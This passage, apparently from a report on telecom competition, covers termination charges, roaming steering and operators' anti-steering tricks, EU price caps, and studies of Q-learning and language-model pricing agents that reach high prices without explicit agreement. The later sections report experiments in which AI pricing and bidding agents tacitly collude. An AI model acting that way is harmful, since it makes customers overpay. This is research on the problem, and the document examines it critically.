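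Bill and keep can also be good for customers. DeGraba, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that both parties to a call should share its cost if both benefit from it. In Armstrong's model with a single call price, the best charge for society is the cost of termination minus twice the benefit of receiving a call. If that benefit is half a cent, the best charge in the example is zero. A regulator therefore can't tell from a zero charge alone, or from unpaid peering between internet providers, whether two networks are weakening competition or being efficient.

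Stopping rivals from agreeing on the charge could make matters worse. A caller's network can reach a customer only through that customer's own network, so each network has a monopoly over access to its customers. If both networks set their charges separately and exploit this monopoly, charges end up higher than under a joint agreement. Armstrong concludes that letting the firms negotiate a common charge is better than having each set its own, and that regulating the charge is better still.

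A European Commission regulation of December 2020 set a single cap on termination charges for all member states. The cap has been 0.2 cents a minute for calls to mobiles since 2024 and 0.07 cents for calls to fixed lines since 2022. In a two-network market like Armstrong's, a charge of 0.2 cents can add at most 0.1 cents a minute to the perceived cost of a call. The Commission must review the cap every five years. In June, BEREC (2026), the body of European telecoms regulators, still used the cap as the test of a fair price when operators resell termination to roaming providers. Its guidelines would keep the latest figure as the benchmark even if the Commission dropped the cap.

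### How a home operator steers its travelling customers

Roaming differs from termination because the home operator can usually choose between several host networks. Besides updating the phone's priority list, it can turn down the phone's request to join a network that it does not prefer. GSMA's *Steering of Roaming Implementation Guidelines* (2022) describes how this works in older networks:

1. The phone picks a foreign network and asks to register. That network forwards the request to the home operator's customer database.
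2. The home operator's steering software intercepts the request and checks which network sent it. If the network is a preferred partner, or is due a share of the traffic, the software lets the request through.
3. Otherwise it returns an error such as "system failure" or "unexpected data value", which would normally report a technical fault.
4. The phone tries again every 15 seconds. After four failed attempts for calls or five for data, which take 60 or 75 seconds, it moves to the next network on its list.
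5. If there is no other network, or the customer has chosen this one by hand, the phone comes back to it. The software can recognise the repeated attempts and let the phone register.

The rejected network loses the customer and also has to handle the failed attempts. Equipment makers estimate that well-run steering adds 10% to 20% to the signalling traffic between networks, but the GSMA also reports much worse cases. In one, an operator deleted the route to its partner across the border, and authentication messages rose from about 121 to 6,883 every 15 minutes. Total signalling traffic rose by nearly 60%.

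Under the GSMA's non-binding guidelines, the rejected network should get an answer within two days if it asks whether the home operator is steering. If the rejected attempts cause severe congestion, the two operators have three days to find a remedy, such as a pause in steering while the rejected network adds capacity. If they find none, the rejected network may stop setting up further roaming services for the home operator, but the existing roaming agreement stays in force. This limited form of retaliation gives the home operator a reason to steer carefully.

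5G changes how the home operator sends its instructions. *What we're seeing in 5G SA roaming* (2025), a post by the steering-software vendor Cellusys, explains that the home operator sends its list of preferred networks through the visited network when the phone registers. The visited network may therefore have to deliver a message that moves a roaming customer to its rival. The 5G standard lets the phone check that nobody has altered the list, and the home operator can ask the phone to confirm receipt.

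### How visited networks resist

*Anti-traffic redirection system*, a patent of the software company Roamware, describes how a host network that keeps losing visitors can try to deceive the steering software. The host's system monitors the replies to registration requests. It infers steering if, for example, a home operator alternately rejects and accepts the same phone within 24 hours, or if the ratio of errors to successes exceeds a limit such as 10%.

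After the first rejection, the host's system sends three false registration requests in the phone's name, so the phone's own second attempt becomes the fifth request. A phone normally gives up on a network after four attempts, so the home operator's software treats a fifth as a sign that the customer insists on this network or has no alternative. It then accepts the registration under an exception meant to keep customers from being stranded, which the host has exploited.

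Roamware also patented the countermeasure. *Method, system and computer program product for countering anti-traffic redirection* (Jiang, 2009) describes software that the home operator uses to detect such deception and steer the phone again. *Anti-inbound traffic redirection system* (2010) describes how one host network sends registration messages to win back a visitor that another host network is trying to take.

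Patents show that a method exists but not how many operators use it. *Anti-steering prevention*, a guide for operators from the software company Software Mind, treats the practice as a continuing problem. It describes "kidnap retention", in which a host holds on to a visitor by sending false registration messages or artificially keeping data sessions open, even when the customer or the home operator is trying to switch networks.

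Steering and resistance to it both affect wholesale prices, because a host has a reason to offer a discount only if it brings more traffic. Suppose that two hosts each get 50 of a home operator's 100 units of traffic, charge 1.30 per unit and have costs of 0.90 per unit, so each earns 20. If one lowers its price to 1.20 and the home operator steers 90 units to it, it earns 27. But if the other host retains 40 units, the cheaper host gets only 60 and earns 18, less than it did before the discount. Effective resistance can therefore keep prices high for every home operator, including those whose customers the hosts never retain.

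### Why steering did not lead to full price competition

In the early days of mobile roaming, home operators had little control over which network a phone joined, so a host network that charged less gained few extra visitors. Lupi and Manenti (2006), in *Roaming the woods of regulation*, noted that roaming prices had stayed surprisingly high while other mobile calls became cheaper. Steering, which lets a home operator send traffic to the cheapest host, should have changed this.

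BEREC's *International Mobile Roaming Regulation* (2010) found that most wholesale roaming agreements were reciprocal, with each operator buying from the partner it sold to. Operators steered most of their customers to these partners' networks and tended to balance the traffic in both directions. Host networks competed strongly only for the remaining traffic, which was often too small to justify a low price.

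If traffic balances exactly, the partners' payments cancel out whatever the unit price, but that price can still affect retail prices. *Do international roaming alliances harm consumers?* (Bühler 2009) models partners in different countries that agree on a wholesale price above cost. Each partner then treats roaming as more expensive and raises its retail price. This makes it a weaker competitor at home, so the domestic rival raises its fixed fee, which lets the first operator charge more. The partners profit even though they don't compete with each other for customers. Without an alliance, competition between hosts would push the wholesale price down, because no single host is indispensable.

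BEREC found that roaming prices in 2010 were far above cost. The average wholesale price of a roaming call was about 21 cents a minute in the first half of that year, while BEREC's cautious estimate of the cost in 2012 was at most 10 cents. Prices for calls and texts stayed close to the regulated maximum, so BEREC attributed their fall to regulation rather than competition. The wholesale price of data was less than half the cap, but still several times what it cost to provide.

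Since then the caps have fallen sharply. The wholesale data cap for 2011–12 was 50 cents a megabyte, or about €500 a gigabyte, and by 2025 it was €1.30 a gigabyte. BEREC (2026), in a benchmark report published in March, gives these figures for the European Economic Area in the third quarter of 2025, with cost estimates from a model made for the European Commission:

| Wholesale roaming | Cap | Average price | Balanced traffic | Unbalanced traffic | Estimated cost |
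|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call, cents per minute | 1.90 | 1.29 | 1.61 | 1.15 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Text message, cents | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.13–0.14 |
| Data, € per gigabyte | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.41–0.55 |

Prices have fallen below the caps, so something else must also be holding them down. When the call cap fell from 2.20 to 1.90 cents in January 2025, the average price of a call stayed at 1.29 cents. Competition for steered traffic is one likely reason prices are below the caps, although the benchmark data cannot separate its effect from other causes.

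Operators with balanced traffic pay each other 40% more for calls and 28% more for data than operators with unbalanced traffic pay. Bühler's model would predict higher prices between such partners, but prices could also be higher because operators whose payments cancel out have little reason to negotiate the rate. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

Operators with nothing to offer in return get worse prices. Virtual operators, which sell mobile service without their own radio network, cannot host a partner's customers. BEREC's limited data show that they pay more than average, often close to the cap. By contrast, the lowest prices in the benchmark are 3 to 4 cents a gigabyte, less than a tenth of the estimated cost.

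### What the European rules now require

Since 2017, EU operators have generally had to let customers roam at domestic prices, within fair-use limits. BEREC (2025) judges the policy a clear success for users and reports high compliance. According to the recitals to the 2022 regulation, published by EU Monitor, low wholesale caps most benefit operators whose customers roam abroad more than visitors roam on their networks. Such an operator pays other operators more than it receives from them and can't recover the difference with a roaming surcharge.

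The 2022 regulation lowered the data cap again, to €1.10 a gigabyte for 2026 and €1.00 from 2027. The rules run until 2032, and since January 2026 they have also covered roaming between the EU and both Ukraine and Moldova. According to BEREC's 2026 guidelines, a network operator must grant every reasonable request for roaming access. It may refuse for technical reasons but not because the applicant is small, competes with it or could go to another host.

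Two operators may also explicitly agree not to apply the caps, for example by agreeing on a flat payment or the purchase of a fixed amount of capacity. A flat payment can help customers because the home operator pays nothing for an extra gigabyte and so has no reason to discourage use. But it ties the home operator's traffic to one host, so other hosts have less traffic to compete for.

### A proposal to keep prices stable

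Wholesale regulation doesn't address retail prices that stay high because operators fear retaliation if they cut them. *Understanding and Preventing Tacit Collusion among Telecommunication Operators* (Maillé, Naldi and Tuffin, 2009) models competition between operators as a repeated game and argues that repeated interaction may explain such prices. Under this kind of collusion, customers overpay and operators have little reason to improve their service. The paper proposes a rule requiring operators to keep prices stable over time.

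A rule of this kind can work by delaying retaliation. In the Bertrand example of the previous section, two firms could sustain the monopoly price with a discount factor of 0.5, because a firm that undercut its rival gained for only one round. If both firms must hold their prices for twelve rounds at a time, a firm that undercuts its rival gains for twelve rounds before the rival can respond. The critical discount factor rises to the twelfth root of 0.5, or about 0.94.

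This rule would not stop patient firms from colluding. If a round is a month and the discount factor is 0.99, firms would have to hold their prices for nearly six years for collusion to break down. A hold that long would also prevent them from passing on lower costs. Still, the rule matters more when software sets prices. A rival gains almost nothing from cutting its price if an agent responds within a minute, but it would gain more if the agent had to wait even a few weeks.

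### What software decides, and what bargaining agents could reproduce

Software already decides which host network a traveller uses, while the price is still mostly negotiated by people. Tietoevry's *Steering of Roaming for 2G, 3G and 4G networks* advertises a system that accepts or rejects registrations in real time by the operator's rules and helps forecast each partner's traffic. Mobileum (formerly Roamware) advertises software in *Steering of Roaming* that learns from the quality of customers' connections and adjusts without manual configuration. When a host uses software to resist steering, its system and the home operator's react to each other within seconds, possibly without staff at either firm noticing.

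Suppose two networks go further and let agents negotiate their termination charge. Each agent has a forecast of its own firm's profit at different charges and is told to maximise that profit. If customers pay only per call, as in the first row of the table of profits, each firm earns 7.3 cents per customer in the market when the charge equals cost, and 8 cents when the charge is 5. Either agent can propose a higher charge and the other will accept, until retail prices reach the monopoly level. The agents never discuss retail prices or threaten each other, and neither needs to watch what the other does afterwards.

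With fixed fees and separate call prices, the same instructions would lead the agents to a charge of zero, and an auditor who looked only for high charges would miss the resulting harm. With a fixed fee and a single call price, profit does not depend on the charge, so neither agent has a reason to reject a charge that leaves customers worse off.

Roaming agents could go wrong under an even simpler instruction, to minimise net payments. If two partners send each other equal traffic, net payments are zero at any price, so an agent has no reason to ask for a lower one, and an old, high rate could persist through every renegotiation. An instruction to keep traffic balanced would also lead each agent to favour its existing partner over a cheaper host.

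In the EU, the termination cap leaves agents little room to raise charges. The roaming caps offer less protection because operators can waive them by agreement. Requiring both operators to agree protects each from a partner that demands too much, but it does not protect customers from a high price that both operators want.

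## Simulations of learning agents that set prices, quantities and bids

The theory of repeated games shows that high prices can last, but it does not explain how two agents that learn only from their own profits would reach them. Economists have therefore built such agents and let them compete in simulated markets, often for hundreds of thousands of rounds. In most of these simulations the agents sell an unspecified product, but simulations from 2026 cover wireless operators that share a frequency band and power generators that share a grid.

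### The two founding experiments

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave each of two firms a Q-learning agent. The firms sold similar but not identical products that cost 1 to make. Each agent chose among 15 prices, from just below the one-shot Nash price of about 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of about 1.93. The state was the pair of prices from the last round, so each agent's table had 225 states and 3,375 values. The discount factor was 0.95. The agents chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. A session ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

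The result is usually given as the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit),

which is 0 under one-shot competition and 1 under monopoly. Over 1,000 sessions it averaged 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High profits alone do not prove collusion, so Calvano and colleagues also tested how the agents responded to a price cut. After learning ended, they forced one agent to undercut its rival for a single round and then let both follow their learned strategies. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In most cases the price war ended after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the agent's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%. Agents without memory, which cannot punish a price cut, priced close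 to the competitive level. Impatient agents did too, with a profit gain of only 16% at a discount factor of 0.35.

Rival programs are unlikely to change their prices at exactly the same moment. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) simulates two Q-learning agents that take turns setting prices, each reacting only to the other's current price. When the agents had few prices to choose from, they often settled on a fixed high price and punished price cuts. With more prices, they increasingly fell into Edgeworth cycles, in which agents undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price.

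Suppose prices move in steps of 1/6 and the cheaper firm sells 1 − p units at price p. One firm charges 4/6, and its rival takes the whole market at 3/6. The firms then undercut each other to 2/6, 1/6 and 0. Neither firm earns anything at 0, so the next to move returns to 4/6. Each firm earns 0.061 per round on average, about half of the 0.125 it would earn if both charged the monopoly price of 0.5. Klein treats a cycle like this as the competitive benchmark, and the cycles that the agents learned had higher average prices. Frequent price cuts are therefore weak evidence that agents are competing hard.

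### Learning agents in a shared band

*Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (Zai and Berry, 2026) applied the same idea to wireless operators. In its model, one incumbent has a licensed band to itself, and several entrants share another band. Customers compare operators by delivered price, which is the price plus a congestion cost equal to the number of customers in the band divided by its width. An entrant that wins a customer also slows service for the other entrants' customers. Operators have no costs, and X customers in total will buy at a delivered price of 1 − X.

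In the main example, the licensed band is twice as wide as the shared one and there are two entrants. If everyone knew the demand and competed once, the entrants would undercut each other to a price of zero, because they offer the same service in the same band. The incumbent could still charge 0.25 for its less crowded band. A cartel of all three would charge 0.5.

The agents do not know the demand, so they learn from their revenue. Each is a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network instead of a table to estimate the value of each action. Each agent chooses from ten prices or quantities and sees what all operators chose in the last K rounds. When the agents had no memory (K = 0), the entrants ended at the lowest available price. With longer memories, they learned higher prices.

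The incumbent stayed near its one-shot equilibrium throughout, and so did the entrants when they chose quantities instead of prices. Zai and Berry attribute this to the quantity game being a potential game, in which a single function rises whenever any one firm improves its own profit. Firms that each pursue their own profit therefore all raise the same function, and they stop at a Nash equilibrium.

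The paper also gives results for two firms without congestion:

| | Learned by the two agents | One-shot Nash | Collusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand price | 0.23 and 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bertrand revenue per firm | 0.067 and 0.063 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Cournot price | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| Cournot revenue per firm | 0.108 and 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.125 |

Zai and Berry interpret the Bertrand figures as partial tacit collusion. But customers buy from whichever firm is cheaper in each round, so they pay less than the average announced price. The two firms together earned 0.130 from 0.840 units, so customers paid about 0.15 per unit.

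The agents may also have had no way to charge zero. In a companion paper, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (Zai and Berry, 2026), agents chose among the prices 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the first paper used the same list, 0.15 is a one-shot equilibrium. Two firms charging 0.15 earn 0.064 each, and one that cuts to 0.05 wins the whole market but earns only 0.048. The first paper's agents earned almost exactly 0.064. Their profit, about half a cartel's, could therefore be the result of ordinary one-shot competition with widely spaced prices.

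### When higher prices raise total welfare

Zai and Berry measure the damage from high prices with the price of collusion, which is total welfare under competition divided by total welfare under collusion. This ratio is normally above 1. When they removed the incumbent and left two entrants in a shared band of width 1, it was about 0.886, so welfare was higher at the learned prices than at the competitive ones.

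This follows from the model's formulas. If both operators charge p, then X customers cause congestion of X, and the delivered price p + X must equal 1 − X, so X = (1 − p)/2. Total welfare is the value of the service to customers minus the congestion they suffer, or X − 1.5X².

| Price | Customers | Price plus congestion | Customers' surplus | Operators' revenue | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
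| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.137 |
| 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.154 |
| 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.053 | 0.114 | 0.167 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.156 |

Welfare at a price of 0.05 is 0.886 times welfare at 0.15, which matches the reported figure. At a very low price, too many people use the band because nobody considers how much each additional customer slows the others. A higher price keeps out those who value the service least.

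But the operators receive more than the entire gain. When the price rises from 0.05 to 0.15, congestion falls by only 0.05, so the delivered price rises and customers lose a fifth of their surplus. A regulator could reduce congestion just as much by charging operators for each customer in the band, and the public would get the money.

The price of 0.15 is also not collusive in the sense of depending on a threat. Zai and Berry show in the companion paper that it too is a one-shot equilibrium in this market, and they call the agents' choice of it over 0.05 a mild form of coordination. Two operators that both charge 0.15 earn 0.032 each, while either could earn only 0.024 by undercutting the other. Agents without memory also reached this price. With three operators, each would earn only 0.021 at 0.15, so undercutting is more profitable, and the three agents in the simulation ended at 0.05.

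Some results in the companion paper go beyond one-shot competition. Agents with longer memories sometimes learned prices above 0.15, though well below the cartel's 0.5. In one example, the agents' experimentation shrank by 10% per round instead of 1%, and both prices ended at about 0.35. But agents that stop experimenting early may never discover that undercutting is profitable. One could check this by forcing one agent to cut its price and watching the other, as Calvano and colleagues did, but neither paper reports such a test.

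The first paper averages its results over six runs, whereas the 2020 experiment used 1,000 sessions. It also contains no results for a promised comparison with another learning method. Its conclusion that congestion fundamentally changes how collusion emerges has little support, since price-setting agents end above the Nash price and quantity-setting agents, which decide how many customers to serve, end close to it with or without congestion. The more useful finding for operators is that quantity-setting agents were no worse for customers than theory predicts, while price-setting agents were less predictable.

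### Generators on a congested grid

In an electricity market, generators submit bids, and the market operator chooses the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any line. Each point in the grid, called a bus, has its own price. When a line is full, it cannot carry any more of the cheaper power, so a generator at the receiving end can raise its bid without losing sales.

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated a grid with seven buses and four generators of 35 to 42 megawatts. Each generator's agent chose how steeply its bid would rise above its true cost as its output increased. It saw its own output and profit and the prices at all buses, but not the other agents' bids. The 18 simulated markets combined three levels of demand, three degrees of difference in costs, and lines with or without binding limits. Within each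 market, demand and costs stayed the same through all 100,000 rounds of training.

Without binding line limits, prices were modestly above the level that bids at true cost would produce. With them, the markups were much larger, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. Such markups could come from tacit collusion or just from the lack of alternatives behind a full line. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore applied three tests to three markets that they judged most informative, all of them with binding limits:

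1. **Punishment.** One agent is made to maximise its immediate profit for a time. Under tacit collusion, the others should lower their bids, which hurts the deviator, and later return to their old ones.
2. **Short sight.** The agents train again with hardly any memory and little weight on future profit. If the threat of punishment kept prices high, they should now fall.
3. **Profitable deviations.** The agents take turns switching to the best reply to the others' current bids. Under tacit collusion, the first to switch should gain at first and later end up with less than before.

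In both markets with low demand, rivals punished a deviation by lowering their bids, then ended the punishment. In one of these markets, one generator did not punish the deviation, but the other two did. When the agents switched to best replies, deviations were profitable at first, but profits then generally fell below their earlier level. In the third market, which had medium demand, rivals did not clearly punish the deviator, and it kept its gain. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the first two markets are consistent with tacit collusion and that the third probably reflects structural market power, which comes from the grid itself.

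The short-sight test was expected to lower bids, but they did not consistently fall in any of the three markets. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou still count the test as support for collusion in the low-demand markets, because the agents no longer punished deviations. But an agent with no record of a deviation cannot respond to it, so the punishment was bound to disappear. The stronger finding is that bids could stay high without punishment. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou acknowledge that market power created by the grid explains at least part of the high bids, even in the markets that passed all three tests.

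The agents were also not fully independent while they learned, because the part of each agent that evaluated its choices could use joint information about the market, which real competitors would not share. The agents used only their own observations when they bid.

A mobile operator with the only spare capacity in an area is much like a generator in an area that can't import more power because its transmission line is full. The mobile operator's agent could learn to charge a high wholesale price without coordinating with a rival. Its software would then contain no strategies for punishing rivals that undercut it, but adding capacity would lower the price.

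*Market Driven Multi-domain Network Service Orchestration in 5G Networks* (Dieye, Jaafar and colleagues, 2020) simulates an auction in which service providers' learning agents bid for an infrastructure owner's network resources. The owner earned most when the bidders competed fully, while the bidders earned most on average when they cooperated. Because the cooperating agents could exchange information, they resembled a bidding ring, a form of explicit collusion, more than rivals that separately learn to restrain their bids.

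### Punishment or failed learning

The dispute over what high learned prices mean is older than the 2020 experiment. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning agents that chose quantities produced less than the one-shot equilibrium. Agents with no memory that cared only about the present produced even less. Since such agents cannot punish rivals, they had probably failed to learn what was best for them.

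Learning agents can end up charging prices above the competitive level because they see only the profit from the price they charged. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes simulations in which this happened to agents with such partial feedback, while agents that also learned what every other price would have earned ended up at competitive prices.

A firm can make a similar mistake with much simpler software. Suppose that firm A sells 10 − 2a + b units when it charges a and its rival charges b, and that the rival's demand has the same form. One-shot competition leads both to charge 3.33, and a cartel would charge 5. Now suppose that A's software estimates demand from A's own prices and ignores the rival's. If the two prices happen to move together, each price rise of 1 reduces A's sales by only one unit instead of two. The software therefore estimates demand as 10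 − a and sets a price of 5, the same as the cartel's. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that prices can come to move together even when the firms experiment independently.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, asked whether the 2020 result was also a mistake of this kind. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and then switched learning off. The average price was about two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, and a forced one-round cut lost money in 92% of pairs, much as in the original. But further tests cast doubt on the idea that the agents had learned to punish:

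- When one agent's price was raised to the monopoly level, the rival responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, as it did after an undercut.
- In 89% of pairs, every one of the 225 possible price combinations led back to the same price or cycle. A return to high prices after a disturbance was therefore inevitable, whatever had caused it.
- When agents played against a program that cooperates until someone undercuts it and then competes forever, 77% undercut it within four rounds.
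- The best possible plan against the partner's fixed strategy raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In only one pair could neither agent gain.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents stop experimenting before they find profitable deviations. The agents' tables could represent real punishment strategies, since hand-written ones fit in them.

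Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They found that after a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would not obviously happen if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point. Pairs of agents that punished more harshly also tended to earn more. In a later paper, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso discuss, they again classified the learned behaviour as genuine collusion, partly because it depended on how much the agents valued the future.

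Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a strategy that cuts its price in response to a price rise can still deter undercutting if it responds to every departure from the usual price. The 17.5% gain is harder to reconcile with the original paper, in which about half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium along the usual price path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier check looked for a gain from changing one step, while their calculation allows a sequence of deviations. Training also affects the gain, which averaged 10.4% in five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in 2020.

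The evidence that agents reach high prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that they punish deviations effectively. Customers pay the same in either case, but high prices are likely to last longer if punishment makes deviations unprofitable. If prices are high only because neither agent has found a profitable deviation, one operator can end the arrangement by installing software that finds one.

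### How long learning takes

At the midpoint of the learning settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, the agents' strategies took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would be 97 years if prices changed every hour. It is also far longer than the period over which profit matters to the agents' objective, since a discount factor of 0.95 gives profit 100 rounds away less than 1% of the weight of current profit. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique published in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective.

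Newer methods can reach high prices faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used neural networks that apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. These agents could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly prices, but the average profit gain was only about 30%, and just 36% of the forced one-round price cuts were unprofitable. Another method in the same paper achieved an average profit gain above 80% in about 5,000 rounds. Its agents charged high prices unconditionally, without punishing rivals, so most economists would not call the result collusion.

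How long this would take in practice depends on how often the agents act:

| Rounds of learning | One price a day | One price an hour | One bid every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14 years | 7 months | 17 days |
| 50,000 | 137 years | 6 years | 6 months |
| 850,000 | 2,300 years | 97 years | 8 years |

A round also has to last long enough for customers to react, as Frick points out. Mobile customers may take weeks or months to switch, so agents could hardly learn this kind of behaviour from live retail tariffs. Such learning is more plausible in electricity auctions, which clear every few minutes, and perhaps in wholesale markets where software chooses a carrier for each call. Pricing agents built on language models are already trained and may not need to learn for so long.

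### Whether the rival uses the same software

An operator could avoid the wait by training its agent in a simulation. But the agent would then learn to coordinate with a simulated rival, and this may not carry over to a real one. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs, with learning switched off, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the Nash and monopoly levels. The agents used the same algorithm and had trained in the same market, and differed only in the partner they had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues tried a similar exchange with learning left on, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

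Collusion may be even less likely between different algorithms. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, describes a simulation in which a DQN agent exploited a slower Q-learning agent instead of colluding with it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, for the same length of training, learned prices were 64% of the way to monopoly when agents had 15 possible prices and 23% when they had 200. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

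Field data suggest that pricing software can nevertheless raise prices. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had both adopted algorithmic pricing but did not change significantly when only one had. Margins rose gradually over a couple of years, which would fit a learning process. But Assad and colleagues had to infer from price patterns which stations used algorithms, so their data do not show whether the software had learned to punish price cuts or had merely failed to find cuts that would have been profitable.

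Rivals that buy their software from the same supplier are the closest real equivalent to the identical agents in the simulations. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) studied large batteries in Australia's electricity market, where some competing owners use the same company's bidding software. Their bids moved together, and more strongly after a reform made it easier to see when power was scarce. Eschenbaum estimated a conduct parameter, which is 0 if a firm considers only its own profit and 1 if it values its rivals' profits as much as its own. The estimate was close to 1, and this conduct cost consumers $5.5 million a year. A competition authority that looked only at who owned the batteries would have counted them as independent competitors.

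## Experiments with language-model agents that negotiate

A language model has already been trained on a large body of text, including textbook accounts of competition, so it can set plausible prices almost at once, unlike the learning agents in the simulations. It can also write messages to its rival. Researchers have mostly studied these two abilities separately. Agents in the pricing experiments see each other's prices but cannot message each other, while those in the telecom prototypes exchange offers but share a single network instead of competing for customers.

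### High prices within 300 rounds

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. In each round, an agent received both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The agents did not know the demand formula or that the rival was software.

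Fish and colleagues told every agent to give top priority to long-run profit, but varied a few other lines of the instructions. One version included a warning against "actions which undermine profitability". The other included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran 21 sessions of 300 rounds with each version. Both led to prices above the one-shot Nash price of 1.47. With the statement about lower pricing, prices ended at 1.69 on average, about halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The warning about profitability led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents with either version answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more, so the difference was not due to knowledge.

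In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model and much more capable than GPT-4. The average price was 1.79, which is above the competitive level. The average profit was 43% of the way from the Nash to the monopoly level, further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's profit had been with the same instructions.

The wording of instructions also affected how agents bid in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item they valued equally, and the winner of each round paid its own bid. In a single auction, competition would leave them with no profit. Each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round when the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when they mentioned that higher bids win more often.

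### Fear of a price war, and how much retaliation there was

Fish and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences about plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they returned to an early round of a finished session, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it set the price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which may account for part of either change but cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

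The agents responded to each other's price cuts, but far more weakly than Q-learning agents responded to a forced cut in the 2020 experiment. When a rival's price fell by 0.10, an agent's price fell in the next round by about 0.01 with the profit version and about 0.002 with the undercutting version.

Undercutting would still be profitable against responses this small. If both firms charge 1.80 in this market, each earns 32.7 per round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.60 earns 36.3. If its rival responds as estimated for the profit version, the rival gradually lowers its price to 1.76, and the cheaper firm still earns 34.7. These estimates come from ordinary price movements, and a large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger response. But when Fish and colleagues paired an agent with the profit version against one with the undercutting version, the second charged less and earned more than its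 rival. The agents' caution about price wars therefore seems to do more to keep prices high than any retaliation they would face.

### What weakens the effect

Rival operators are unlikely to use identical agents with identical instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the agents one feature at a time. To vary patience, they instructed some agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and others over a short one.

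| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent that still learns | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
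| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the agents lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The result for three agents fits the paper's title poorly, since many mobile markets have three or four networks. Part of the increase from two to three agents may come from the benchmark, because a third firm lowers the competitive price. Even so, the agents kept prices well above the competitive price.

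The two studies' findings on patience seem to conflict. Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and prices hardly changed. Their agents even wrote about price wars more often. But these agents still had to maximise profit over many rounds, whereas the short-sighted agents in the other study had a short horizon. A vague instruction to prefer early profit may be too weak to change prices much.

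In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. The firms in their experiments sold identical products, so one-shot competition would drive the price almost to cost. When agents read the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every round, prices stayed high. In another arrangement, the model received only a summary of its own results every 25 rounds and returned a probability for each possible price. Ordinary software then used these probabilities to draw the prices for the next rounds. When both firms used this arrangement, prices fell towards cost. This arrangement also needs far fewer calls to the model, so an operator pricing many cheap items, such as phone calls, might choose it just to save money.

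Mixed pairs sometimes followed a pattern that Bichler and colleagues call anchor-and-harvest. One agent holds a high price, and the other learns how far to undercut it to win customers. The first then briefly cuts its price to make some sales before returning to the high price. Both firms' prices can stay above cost even though the firms keep undercutting each other.

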